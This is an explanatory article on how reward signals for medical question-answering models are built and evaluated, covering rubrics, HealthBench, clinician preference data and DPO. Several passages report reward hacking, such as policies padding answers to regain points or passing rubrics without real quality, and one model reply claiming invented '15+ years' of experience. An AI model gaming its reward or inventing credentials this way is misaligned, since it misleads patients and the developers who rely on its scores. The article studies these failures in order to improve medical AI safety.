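# Training and evaluating reward signals for medical question answering in language models

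## How medical answers are scored, and why scoring them is hard

A reward signal is a number that rates a language model's answer during training. Developers of medical question-answering systems use reward signals to train a model to give answers that a clinician would call correct, safe and useful, and they use closely related scores afterwards to test whether the training worked. Nobody can measure these qualities directly, so every score in use is a proxy for them, and a model that learns to raise its score may not learn to give better advice.

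*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure that over 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians, 45% of whom used OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, for clinical queries.

### The training loop

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which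 had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The further training usually begins with worked examples. Developers show the model questions paired with good answers, and it learns the format by the same next-token prediction as before. Reinforcement learning comes next. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that produces answers to questions. In each round, the policy receives a question, say about a child with a fever, and writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, which serves as the reward signal. An update rule then adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the wording of high-scoring answers slightly more probable and that of low-scoring answers slightly less. Over many questions, the policy shifts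 toward whatever kinds of answers score highly.

During the reinforcement step, the policy sees no example answers to copy. It learns only from scores on the answers it writes, so it cannot be rewarded for a good answer it never writes. Training also requires many scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a fairly small model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled 16 answers to each, or about 320,000 answers in a single pass. Doctors cannot read answers at that rate, so training has to rely on an automatic scorer that approximates their judgment.

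### Where the scores come from

One proxy for the quality of a medical answer is clinicians' preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict how raters would judge a new answer, and its prediction becomes the score. Doctors can take a clumsy warning or a falsely reassuring tone into account without having to write a rule about it. However, Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and the biases of particular raters.

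An answer key gives a much cleaner score. An answer checker, which is a program or a model with a narrow matching task, compares the policy's final answer with the key and returns right or wrong. This result is a verifiable reward, and training on it is known as RLVR, a name Lambert dates to his team's work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this training, recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model. But a checker that looks only at the final answer does not penalize a dangerous explanation leading up to it.

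A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question, each of which an answer either meets or does not. A second language model, called the judge, checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points to get a score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) says rubrics have become the dominant approach to grading open medical answers because physicians write the criteria once and a model can then apply them to any number of answers. It also warns that a physician's authorship might assure readers that a rubric's medical content is right without making the rubric a valid measuring instrument. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground between answer keys and preferences, and note that an answer key is formally a rubric with a single criterion.

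Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that even a detailed rubric does not solve the problem, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and answers that pass can still lack the quality that the rubric approximates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and all three kinds of score are open to it to some degree.

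### How far a medical question can be checked

Reinforcement learning with an answer key had its first large successes in mathematics and programming because a program can check answers in those fields quickly. It can compare a proposed value for 17 × 24 with 408, or run a sorting function on a thousand lists and check the outputs. The comparison fully establishes whether the arithmetic is right, though the tests might miss an error in the sorting function. Medical questions range from ones that can be checked almost this well to ones that can't be checked this way at all.

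To score a multiple-choice exam item, a checker needs to read only one letter. For example, an item might describe a man who develops a persistent dry cough two weeks after starting a drug for high blood pressure, and ask which drug is the most likely cause: (A) amlodipine, (B) lisinopril, (C) hydrochlorothiazide or (D) metoprolol. The key is B. Large sets of such items exist. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists MedQA, built from questions in the style of the US licensing exam; MedMCQA, with over 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams; and PubMedQA, which asks for yes, no or maybe on the basis of research abstracts. The best known of these leave the strongest systems little room to improve. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA.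 A policy that gets every item right earns the same score every time, so the score gives training no signal for further improvement.

**For a closed question with one short answer**, a response is either right or wrong, and scoring errors come from misreading the response. For example, if the question asks for the antidote for paracetamol overdose, the reference answer (one that experts accept as good) is acetylcysteine. "NAC" is equally right, but a program that compares spelling would reject it. A program that accepts any text containing "acetylcysteine" would also accept a sentence advising against the drug. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which deals with questions that come with an expert-written reference answer, names faulty extraction and faulty matching as sources of error in the reward.

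An open request for advice, such as "I've just found out I have high blood pressure. What should I change?", has many good answers. A reply can be accurate about salt and exercise and still fail because it omits the symptoms that call for urgent care or overwhelms the reader with detail. Mahmoud and colleagues list factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and quality of reasoning as things an open answer must get right at the same time. No answer key covers all of that, but parts of the answer, such as a threshold or a drug interaction, can still be checked. A rubric is essentially an attempt to divide the whole answer into parts like these.

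Some questions leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take for my back?" The safe reply depends on whether the person has kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer, takes a blood thinner, or is pregnant. An answer key containing the standard dose would reward a model for giving that dose without asking about any of these.

Exam-style tests give too little attention to questions of this last sort, because the exam writer has already put the necessary facts in the question. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, notes that patients often leave out necessary details at first, partly because they do not know which details matter. In one recurring pattern, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that a clinician said it was genetic and needed no action. The omission is hard to spot from the outside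 because, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes, a model can produce a confident answer by silently filling in values for things it never asked about. In clinical medicine, the difference between what a clinician knows at the bedside and what the decision requires is called the "inference gap".

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) suggests that some failures occur because the question lacks the information needed to choose among several plausible replies. In those cases, more medical knowledge may not help much, and improving the final text alone may not be enough. Murphy and Saenz (2026) describe the resulting problem for rewards in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. Two systems may recommend the same correct treatment, one after obtaining the findings that justify it and the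 other after a single question and a lucky guess. A reward for the final action scores them equally, even though the system that guessed will fail as soon as the case changes.

### Why patient outcomes rarely supply the check

Whether the patient gets better can rarely be used as a training signal, though it would be medicine's equivalent of testing a program by running it. The most obvious reason is that no patient acts on the hundreds of thousands of answers a policy writes during training, so those answers have no outcomes.

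Records of ordinary care are also hard to use for scoring answers, because outcomes come late. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) observes that results such as death or the length of treatment become visible only when treatment ends. By then clinicians have made many decisions, each depending on earlier ones, and the final result does not show which of them led to it.

Often nobody records the outcome in a usable form. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) reviews how doctors learn from experience and finds that the feedback they get is poor. A diagnostic error may never be discovered, and because several physicians typically treat each patient, any one of them may never learn how the case ended. An emergency clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*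 said that often no feedback arrives unless the patient comes back. Linking an outcome to an answer someone read on a phone is even harder than linking it to the doctor who examined the patient. In October 2026, the Russian technology press article *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* reported that physicians had reviewed more than 600,000 outputs of OpenAI's consumer health product, but that no data had appeared on what happened to its users.

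Outcomes also have many causes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) models a case in which the treating doctor can see a patient's frailty and other illnesses, which affect both the choice of treatment and the result, but the data do not include them. If doctors reserve an aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, the records will make that treatment look harmful, and a policy rewarded on those records would learn to avoid it. Doctors make a similar mistake when they change how they prescribe after one bad result, which is very weak evidence that the prescription was wrong. Caddick and colleagues describe a study of warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors routinely prescribe to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. After one of their own patients on the drug had a severe bleed, physicians were about 20% less likely to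 prescribe it to such patients for at least a year.

### HealthBench

Because outcome data are unavailable and exam questions are running out, much of the evidence on medical rewards rests on a single set of rubrics, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. Its makers generated some of the conversations synthetically and produced others by having people probe models for weaknesses. The company worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The conversations range from a single message to several turns, and each ends with a user message to which the model under test replies.

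Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, never zero. Points are positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge scores each criterion in a separate request, which contains the conversation, the reply and that criterion. An invented example for the ibuprofen question is the criterion "Asks whether the user takes a blood-thinning medicine", worth 6 points. If the reply only gives a dose and advises taking it with food, the judge marks the criterion as not met and the reply earns nothing for it. If the reply also asks about warfarin or similar drugs, the judge marks the criterion as met and adds 6 points. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives an average of 11.4 criteria per conversation.

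A conversation's score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive points available. Ravichandran and colleagues, who tested their own employer's medical assistant, give an example that includes a penalty. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was still bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure was falling. The assistant recommended fluids (7 points) and more clotting factor, but gave no dose (8 points missed) and did not say to call for help at once (10 points missed). A separate criterion deducted 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The reply therefore scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12, and omitting the call for help lowered its total by 20 points.

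Descriptions of the protocol differ on how to handle negative scores. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues raises a conversation's negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for single conversations and weights all conversations equally. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source reimplementation, limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, according to its documentation. This matters because raising each conversation's negative score to zero hides the difference between a useless reply and a harmful one.

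OpenAI's own setup uses its GPT-4.1 model as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that the grader's verdicts matched those of doctors about as well as doctors matched one another. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because physicians disagree on a fair share of cases. The comparison used 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations and that physicians validated as a group. Physicians gave 60,896 met-or-not-met verdicts on 29,511 pairings of a reply with one of these criteria. OpenAI also published two subsets: HealthBench Consensus, with the 3,671 conversations to which positive consensus criteria apply, and HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models.

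Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes, with the following counts from Inspect Evals.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits advice to local resources, norms and diseases |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Expresses doubt where the evidence or the case is unclear |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits its language to a layperson or a professional |
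| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing details and asks for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises urgent cases without sending everyone to hospital |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles notes, laboratory results and documents accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives neither too little detail nor too much |

A second set of labels sorts the criteria by the quality they test. Completeness accounts for 39% of them, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. A reply that mentions more things therefore has more chances to earn points, though it also risks more penalties. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries and counted 41,180 criteria, of which 12,218, or about 30%, were about content to avoid.

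HealthBench is much closer to real use than an exam, but comparisons between models and physicians on it probably favor the models, because doctors do not normally write long chat replies, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges. Its coverage is also uneven. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000. Of these, 26.8% were about postpartum depression, 4.5% (about fifteen conversations) about suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about three) about psychosis. A model could mishandle all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its overall score.

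## Learning from clinicians' preferences

A clinician can choose one answer over another because of anything they notice, but a preference pair doesn't record the reason, so anyone who trains on it has to guess. Much of the argument over using preferences as a reward signal is about how often clinicians choose an answer for its medical safety.

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study in which physicians compared answers to 1,066 consumer health questions. They preferred the answers of Google's Med-PaLM 2 to those of other physicians on eight of nine measures. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate the model, which they had trained on exam questions and 64 example answers to consumer questions.

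### From a question to a trained policy

Developers first choose the questions, and a reward model is likely to be most reliable on the kinds of question for which clinicians judged answers. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians type their own questions into a website open only to clinicians. About a third of the questions were about medical facts or evidence, another third were about treatment and guidelines, and a fifth described a case to diagnose. About 20% of the conversations had several turns. A set of exam questions would leave out much of this range.

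Each question needs two answers for a clinician to compare. They can come from the policy or from other models. MedArena, for example, draws two models at random from a pool of 12. The pairing limits what the reward model can learn from the clinician's choice. If both answers contain the right warning, choosing between them gives no evidence that the warning matters.

The clinician should not know which model wrote which answer, and the order should be random, since a rater might favor a familiar name or the answer on the left. MedArena labels the answers A and B, waits until both are complete, and then lets clinicians pick A, B, "tie" or "neither". Platforms that force a choice between A and B lose the information in the last two options. In medicine "neither" may be the most important option, because without it a clinician has to choose one of two dangerous answers as the better one. *Fully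 Open Meditron* (2026), which used a language model instead of clinicians to compare medical models, allowed ties but had no option for rejecting both answers.

With enough pairs, developers can fit a reward model. The usual way to connect its scores, r, to the clinicians' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, a project on medical reward models from the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, use it in this form, where q is the question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

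$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_w) - r(q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(q,y_w) - r(q,y_l)\big)$$

For example, suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. One answer includes questions about kidney disease and blood thinners before giving a dose, and the reward model scores it 1.8. The other gives only the dose and scores 0.8. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a clinician will prefer the first answer. If the clinician prefers it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the clinician prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The update then narrows the gap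 instead of widening it, and the gradient with respect to each score is nearly three times as large. Two equal scores give a 50% prediction and a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the clinician prefers.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so there is no score above which an answer counts as safe. A high score means that clinicians would probably prefer the answer to other answers to the same question, but if all of them omit an urgent warning, the highest-scoring answer will omit it too.

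The last step is to train the policy against the fitted reward model. Geng and colleagues did this on 10,000 questions using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generated eight answers to each question, and the update favored those that scored higher than the others in their group. The update also penalized drifting far from the starting model, which helps because the reward model's scores become less reliable as answers become less like those in the preference pairs.

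*CLR-voyance* (2026) compared preference models with verdicts on which two clinicians agreed, and showed that general-purpose scorers can fail badly on unfamiliar medical answers. On cases from a group of spine patients, the clinicians preferred a small specialised model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of decisive verdicts. Except for MedGemma-27B, which reached 40.9%, the off-the-shelf preference models matched the clinicians on fewer than 15% of these comparisons, about the same as always picking GPT-5. When the same two models were compared on cases from a group of obesity patients, all the preference models agreed with the clinicians 72–80% of the time. A policy trained on such a scorer might improve in one specialty and get worse in the other, while its reward rose in both.

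### Direct preference optimization

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

It works because of a link between rewards and policies. Suppose developers want the highest possible reward while keeping the policy close to a frozen copy of the starting model, which they call the reference policy, π_ref. A number β sets how strongly they hold it there. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, this problem has an exact solution: the best policy, π*, takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Turned around, the same equation gives the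 reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(q,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \ln Z(q)$$

The term Z(q) is a sum over every possible answer to the question, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy being trained, π, and its frozen copy:

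$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

When training starts, the two policies are identical, so the gap is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. Small changes to each token's probability add up. If β is 0.1 and each answer has 500 tokens, making every token of the preferred answer 1% more likely and every token of the rejected one 1% less likely produces a gap of about 1, which gives the same 73% as in the ibuprofen case.

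The original paper reports that DPO performs as well as or better than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but leaves open how well DPO carries over to answers unlike those in its data. I think that question matters more for medicine. A reward model can score new answers from the policy, including ones with a new kind of mistake, whereas ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Geng and colleagues compared the methods on their own medical benchmark, where DPO scored 72.05% overall, Proximal Policy Optimization (an older reinforcement method) 74.20%, and GRPO 76.39%. They attribute DPO's lower score to its fixed pairs. The differences are modest and come from one benchmark, so they don't settle the question.

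DPO also removes a chance to inspect the reward signal before training the policy. Developers can test a separate reward model on pairs where one answer is clearly dangerous, and reject the model if it scores the dangerous answer higher. With DPO, the policy learns any bias in the clinicians' choices directly, and developers will see that bias only if they test the policy's answers or calculate the rewards implied by its probabilities.

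### Single scores, pairwise choices and separate criteria

The simplest alternative to a pairwise choice is to have the clinician score each answer, for example from 1 to 5. The scores show how good the clinician thought each answer was, and they can mark both answers in a pair as unacceptable. However, Geng and colleagues point out that raters use such scales differently. A strict physician may give a 3 to an answer that a generous physician would give a 5, and a reward model that treats the numbers as equivalent will partly learn who did the rating.

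Pairwise choices largely avoid the problem of some raters being stricter than others, because the same person judges both answers. But they don't record how much better the chosen answer is, or why. A choice between a good answer and a lethal one produces the same label as a choice between two good answers with different layouts. MedArena gives clinicians an optional box to explain their choices, but they filled it in for only 153 of 1,571.

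Rating answers on several criteria records more of a clinician's reasons than a single preference does, but it takes longer. In the work of Geng and colleagues, an expert needed about 30 minutes to check two answers against a full set of criteria. One of their cases shows why the extra detail is useful. A man wrote about his pregnant wife, whose previous pregnancy had ended because of a severe structural malformation, and asked whether her new blood screening was good news. One reply explained that the result was reassuring about chromosomal conditions but could not rule out a structural defect, and recommended a detailed scan at 18–20 weeks. The other was warmer and read the numbers correctly, but claimed "15+ years" of reviewing such reports, experience that a language model doesn't have. If a clinician picked the warmer reply, the preference pair would train a reward model to favor everything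 about it, including the false credentials. With separate criteria, the clinician could rate the reply highly for warmth and still mark it down for the invented experience.

Their method sorts criteria into three groups. Proficiency covers criteria such as accuracy and completeness, each with its own weight. Excellence adds a bonus for qualities such as empathy. Safety lists violations that should count decisively against an answer. To compare two answers, they first count safety violations, and the answer with fewer wins. If the answers tie, the one with higher proficiency wins, and excellence counts only if proficiency is also tied.

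To train a reward model on this, they split each pair into one example per criterion and label each example separately. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the reward depends on the criterion as well as the question and the answer. The warmer reply about the screening can therefore be labeled better on empathy and worse on safety.

Policy training again requires a single number, so they add the bonuses to the proficiency score and cap the total slightly above 1. For each safety violation, they subtract a penalty at least as large as the cap, so that no amount of warmth or detail can offset it. In an invented example, each excellence criterion earns a bonus of 0.1, and the cap and the penalty are both 1.2. The careful reply might earn 0.8 for proficiency and one bonus, for a total of 0.9. The reply with false credentials might earn 0.9 and three bonuses, reach the cap of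 1.2, and drop to zero after the penalty.

With a veto this strong, a mistake in the criteria can rule out a good reply. In another of their cases, someone asked about an 83-year-old aunt with newly diagnosed liver cancer and began with "If you are a doctor". A language model had drafted the criteria, which vetoed a good reply because it disclosed that it came from an AI. A medical expert caught the error and rewrote the criterion.

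Clinicians' opinions reach the training data indirectly. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria for about 50,000 instructions, and medical professionals corrected samples in batches of 500 to improve later criteria. GPT-4.1 then graded each answer on each criterion. GPT-4.1's labels agreed with those of human experts 93.2% of the time. Licensed physicians labeled every item only in the separate test set of 795 questions.

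On that test set, the resulting reward model agreed with the physicians on 87.39% of the pairs that differed on safety. PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general preference model, agreed with them on 79.39% of the proficiency pairs but only 60.43% of the safety pairs, where guessing would get about half. This is evidence that a model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to spot dangerous ones. I wouldn't rely on the exact margin, though, because there were only 230 safety pairs and the test criteria came from the same process as the training criteria.

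The most important comparison here is between one blended reward and separate criteria. Geng and colleagues report that a policy trained on a blended score reached 91.20% on proficiency but 81.50% on safety, while one trained on separate criteria reached 90.85% and 90.26%. They also report that policies trained with a softer safety penalty wrote very long answers to regain the points they had lost. The direction of the effect is plausible, but their best policy's scores on proficiency, excellence and safety are identical to three scores they report elsewhere for the reward model, even though the policy was tested on writing answers and the reward model on grading them. Their main results also list 90.26% as the reward model's accuracy on proficiency and give a lower figure for safety. At least one of these tables is probably mislabeled, so the size of the safety gain is uncertain.

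### Whether clinicians choose the safer answer

All of this matters less if clinicians tend to choose the safer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest source of evidence on this question here, argues that they don't do so reliably and concludes that preference is "a poor proxy" for signals of clinical safety. Its data come from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians choose between two anonymous answers and also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A rating of −1 or −2 marks a clinically meaningful failure. The data comprise 26,804 choices from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, on the answers of 13 models to 9,236 prompts.

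Their most direct test compares a clinician's choice with the same clinician's ratings, using the 5,168 choices with complete data, about a fifth of the total. On harmlessness, clinicians rated the chosen answer worse than the rejected one in 4.0% of these choices, and no better in 46.0%. On accuracy, the figures were 2.1% and 39.0%. In 19.8% of these choices, the chosen answer was rated no better on any of the safety-related criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty.

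Clinicians chose the answer they had rated safer in 54.0% of votes. Most of the other 46.0% were ties. The two answers got the same harmlessness rating in 42.0% of votes, and clinicians chose the answer they had rated less safe in 4.0%. Where the ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time, so their preferences were a good proxy for the ratings in those cases.

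Elhassan and colleagues call the tied votes "non-informative", which is fair in the narrow sense that a reward model can't learn anything about harm from a tie. But a tie doesn't imply that the clinician neglected safety. If both answers were harmless, choosing the clearer one was sensible. A tie between two dangerous answers would be much more worrying, and the published rates combine the two cases.

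The 93% may also be too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. Someone who likes an answer overall will probably rate it higher on everything. Ratings from a different clinician might match the choice less often.

Elhassan and colleagues also examined what drives the choices by fitting two statistical models. One predicted each choice from differences in accuracy and harmlessness, and the other used length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 as predictions become certain and correct. The model based on accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and the one based on surface features fit slightly better, at 0.588. The surface-feature model also fit better in every specialty group with at least 100 comparisons, and the gap was widest in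 urology.

The overall difference is small. In the terms of the ibuprofen example, a pseudo-R² of 0.551 corresponds to an average loss of about 0.31, the loss from giving the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 0.588 corresponds to a chance of about 75%. Using both sets of features together gave 0.731, far less than the sum of their separate values, so most of what one set explains is also explained by the other. Adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raised the pseudo-R² by 0.143, and adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raised it by 0.180.

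I also don't think completeness is superficial. An answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is dangerous because it is incomplete. HealthBench evaluates completeness as a separate quality and has more criteria for it than for accuracy. Clarity is partly clinical too, because a patient has to understand a dose to take it safely. Only length is plainly superficial, but the analysis pools all three features, so it doesn't show how much length contributes on its own.

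Refusals and advice to seek further care explained almost nothing about clinicians' choices (pseudo-R² of 0.0002), but each appeared in fewer than 2% of answers in the breakdown by prompt length. Behaviors that rare could hardly explain many choices, whatever clinicians thought of them, so the result is weak evidence for the authors' interpretation that clinicians don't penalize caution.

The evidence is mixed on whether length itself affects clinicians' preferences. Elhassan and colleagues found that winning answers were systematically longer. MedArena shows the same pattern, with a median of 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. But when Wu and colleagues added length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model of their data, length had almost no effect of its own, while bold text and lists did. Long answers often contain more of both, so the analysis may not fully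 separate the effect of length from that of formatting. Clinicians who gave a reason mentioned depth and detail most often, in about a third of cases, and accuracy in about a fifth. A preference pair doesn't show whether the extra detail was padding or something useful, such as a contraindication the other answer missed.

### Preferred models and safe models

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models, using the Bradley-Terry formula to give one score to each model instead of each answer. The table shows their results for the 12 models they list, in order of preference. A failure is a rating of −1 or −2.

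| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Also judged on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
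| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The paper's most striking result is that GPT-OSS, the model clinicians preferred most, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. The paper contrasts its 18.0% rate with the 7.2% of a more conservative model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But clinicians ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash second, and based on the two models' preference scores, GPT-OSS would win only about 52% of their direct comparisons. The example therefore shows that a preference ranking can miss a large difference in safety, but not that clinicians generally rank safer models lower.

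Some of the paper's other statements don't match its table. According to the text, some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every model's average for harmlessness is positive, and only Qwen-VL Max, in ninth place, has a negative average for accuracy. A figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the values in the table give about −0.06. With only 12 models, a correlation that close to zero is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction, so it can't show whether preference tracks safety.

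The paper acknowledges that the models also faced different cases. Five models had to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and clinicians marked 89.9% of answers in that category as failing on accuracy or harmlessness. These failures lower the scores of the models that can read images, but are little evidence of how they handle written questions. The two Llama models' perfect accuracy records are just as hard to interpret. The uncertainty range around the plain version's average extends to 2.32 on a scale that stops at 2, which suggests very few ratings.

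### Adjusting the votes, and what follows for training

Elhassan and colleagues propose using clinicians' ratings to correct their choices. If a clinician prefers answer A but rates answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the vote for B, then refit the Bradley-Terry model. They report that several of the more conservative models rise in the ranking and that some persuasive but clinically weaker ones fall.

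The rule is easy to apply but changes less than its description suggests. If the 5,168 votes with complete data are typical, it reverses at most about 6% of votes. It leaves all ties unchanged, including any between two dangerous answers. It can also replace a safer winner with a less safe one, because a higher rating on either criterion is enough to reverse a vote. This happens when the clinician chose the safer answer but the rejected one was slightly more accurate. Putting harmlessness ahead of accuracy, as Geng and colleagues put safety ahead of proficiency, would avoid this.

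Elhassan and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so I can only infer how they would affect training. The low rate of contradictions is encouraging, since few pairs would directly train a reward model to prefer harm. The ties worry me more. In about 42% of the votes, the clinician considered the two answers equally harmless, so a reward model can learn only from what else separated them, which may often be clarity or length. That is harmless when the model is only used to rank finished answers, but training pushes a policy toward whatever raises the score, and the policy can write answers that are longer and more polished than any the clinicians compared. A mild preference for detail could then grow into a strong one, and nothing in the tied pairs would counter it.

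An overall preference score can hide how little a model has improved on safety. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) compared a model trained on several kinds of preference with the model it started from. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained version overall in nearly 100% of comparisons, but on safety in only about 54%, so training made the answers slightly safer at best. The starting model may already have been safe on most of these questions, which would leave little room for improvement, and the verdicts came from a language model rather than from clinicians.

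Developers who want to train on clinicians' choices should collect a harmlessness rating with each one, so that they can remove or relabel pairs in which the choice and the rating conflict and see how many of the remaining pairs provide any information about safety. They could also deliberately build pairs in which the safer answer is shorter or plainer, since ordinary sampling may produce few of these. To test whether these changes lead to a safer policy, they could train two copies of the same model, one on the raw choices and one on the adjusted ones, and ask clinicians who made none of the choices to rate the harm in each copy's answers.

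## How few clinicians rate answers, and how often they disagree

Developers already struggle to get enough of clinicians' time, and they need more of it to collect a harmlessness rating with every choice or to have new clinicians check a trained policy. Even in HealthBench, usually only two physicians judged a given reply on a given criterion. They disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, and the data don't show which of them was right.

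### How many clinicians stand behind a dataset

Some medical datasets depend on the judgments of a few people. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow cancer guidelines, and six experts scored a sample of its questions. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge pairs of answers about medical images, using three general practitioners' choices as the standard. The table compares these with HealthBench and with MOOVE, the platform behind the preference data of Elhassan and colleagues.

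| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Opinions per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench verdicts | 186 physicians | 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion | 2 in 94.1% of cases, never more than 5 |
| MOOVE | More than 736 clinicians | 26,804 choices and about 377,000 ratings | About 3 choices per question, on average |
| Med-RewardBench | 3 general practitioners | 1,026 pairs of answers, compared on six qualities | Majority vote in uncertain cases |
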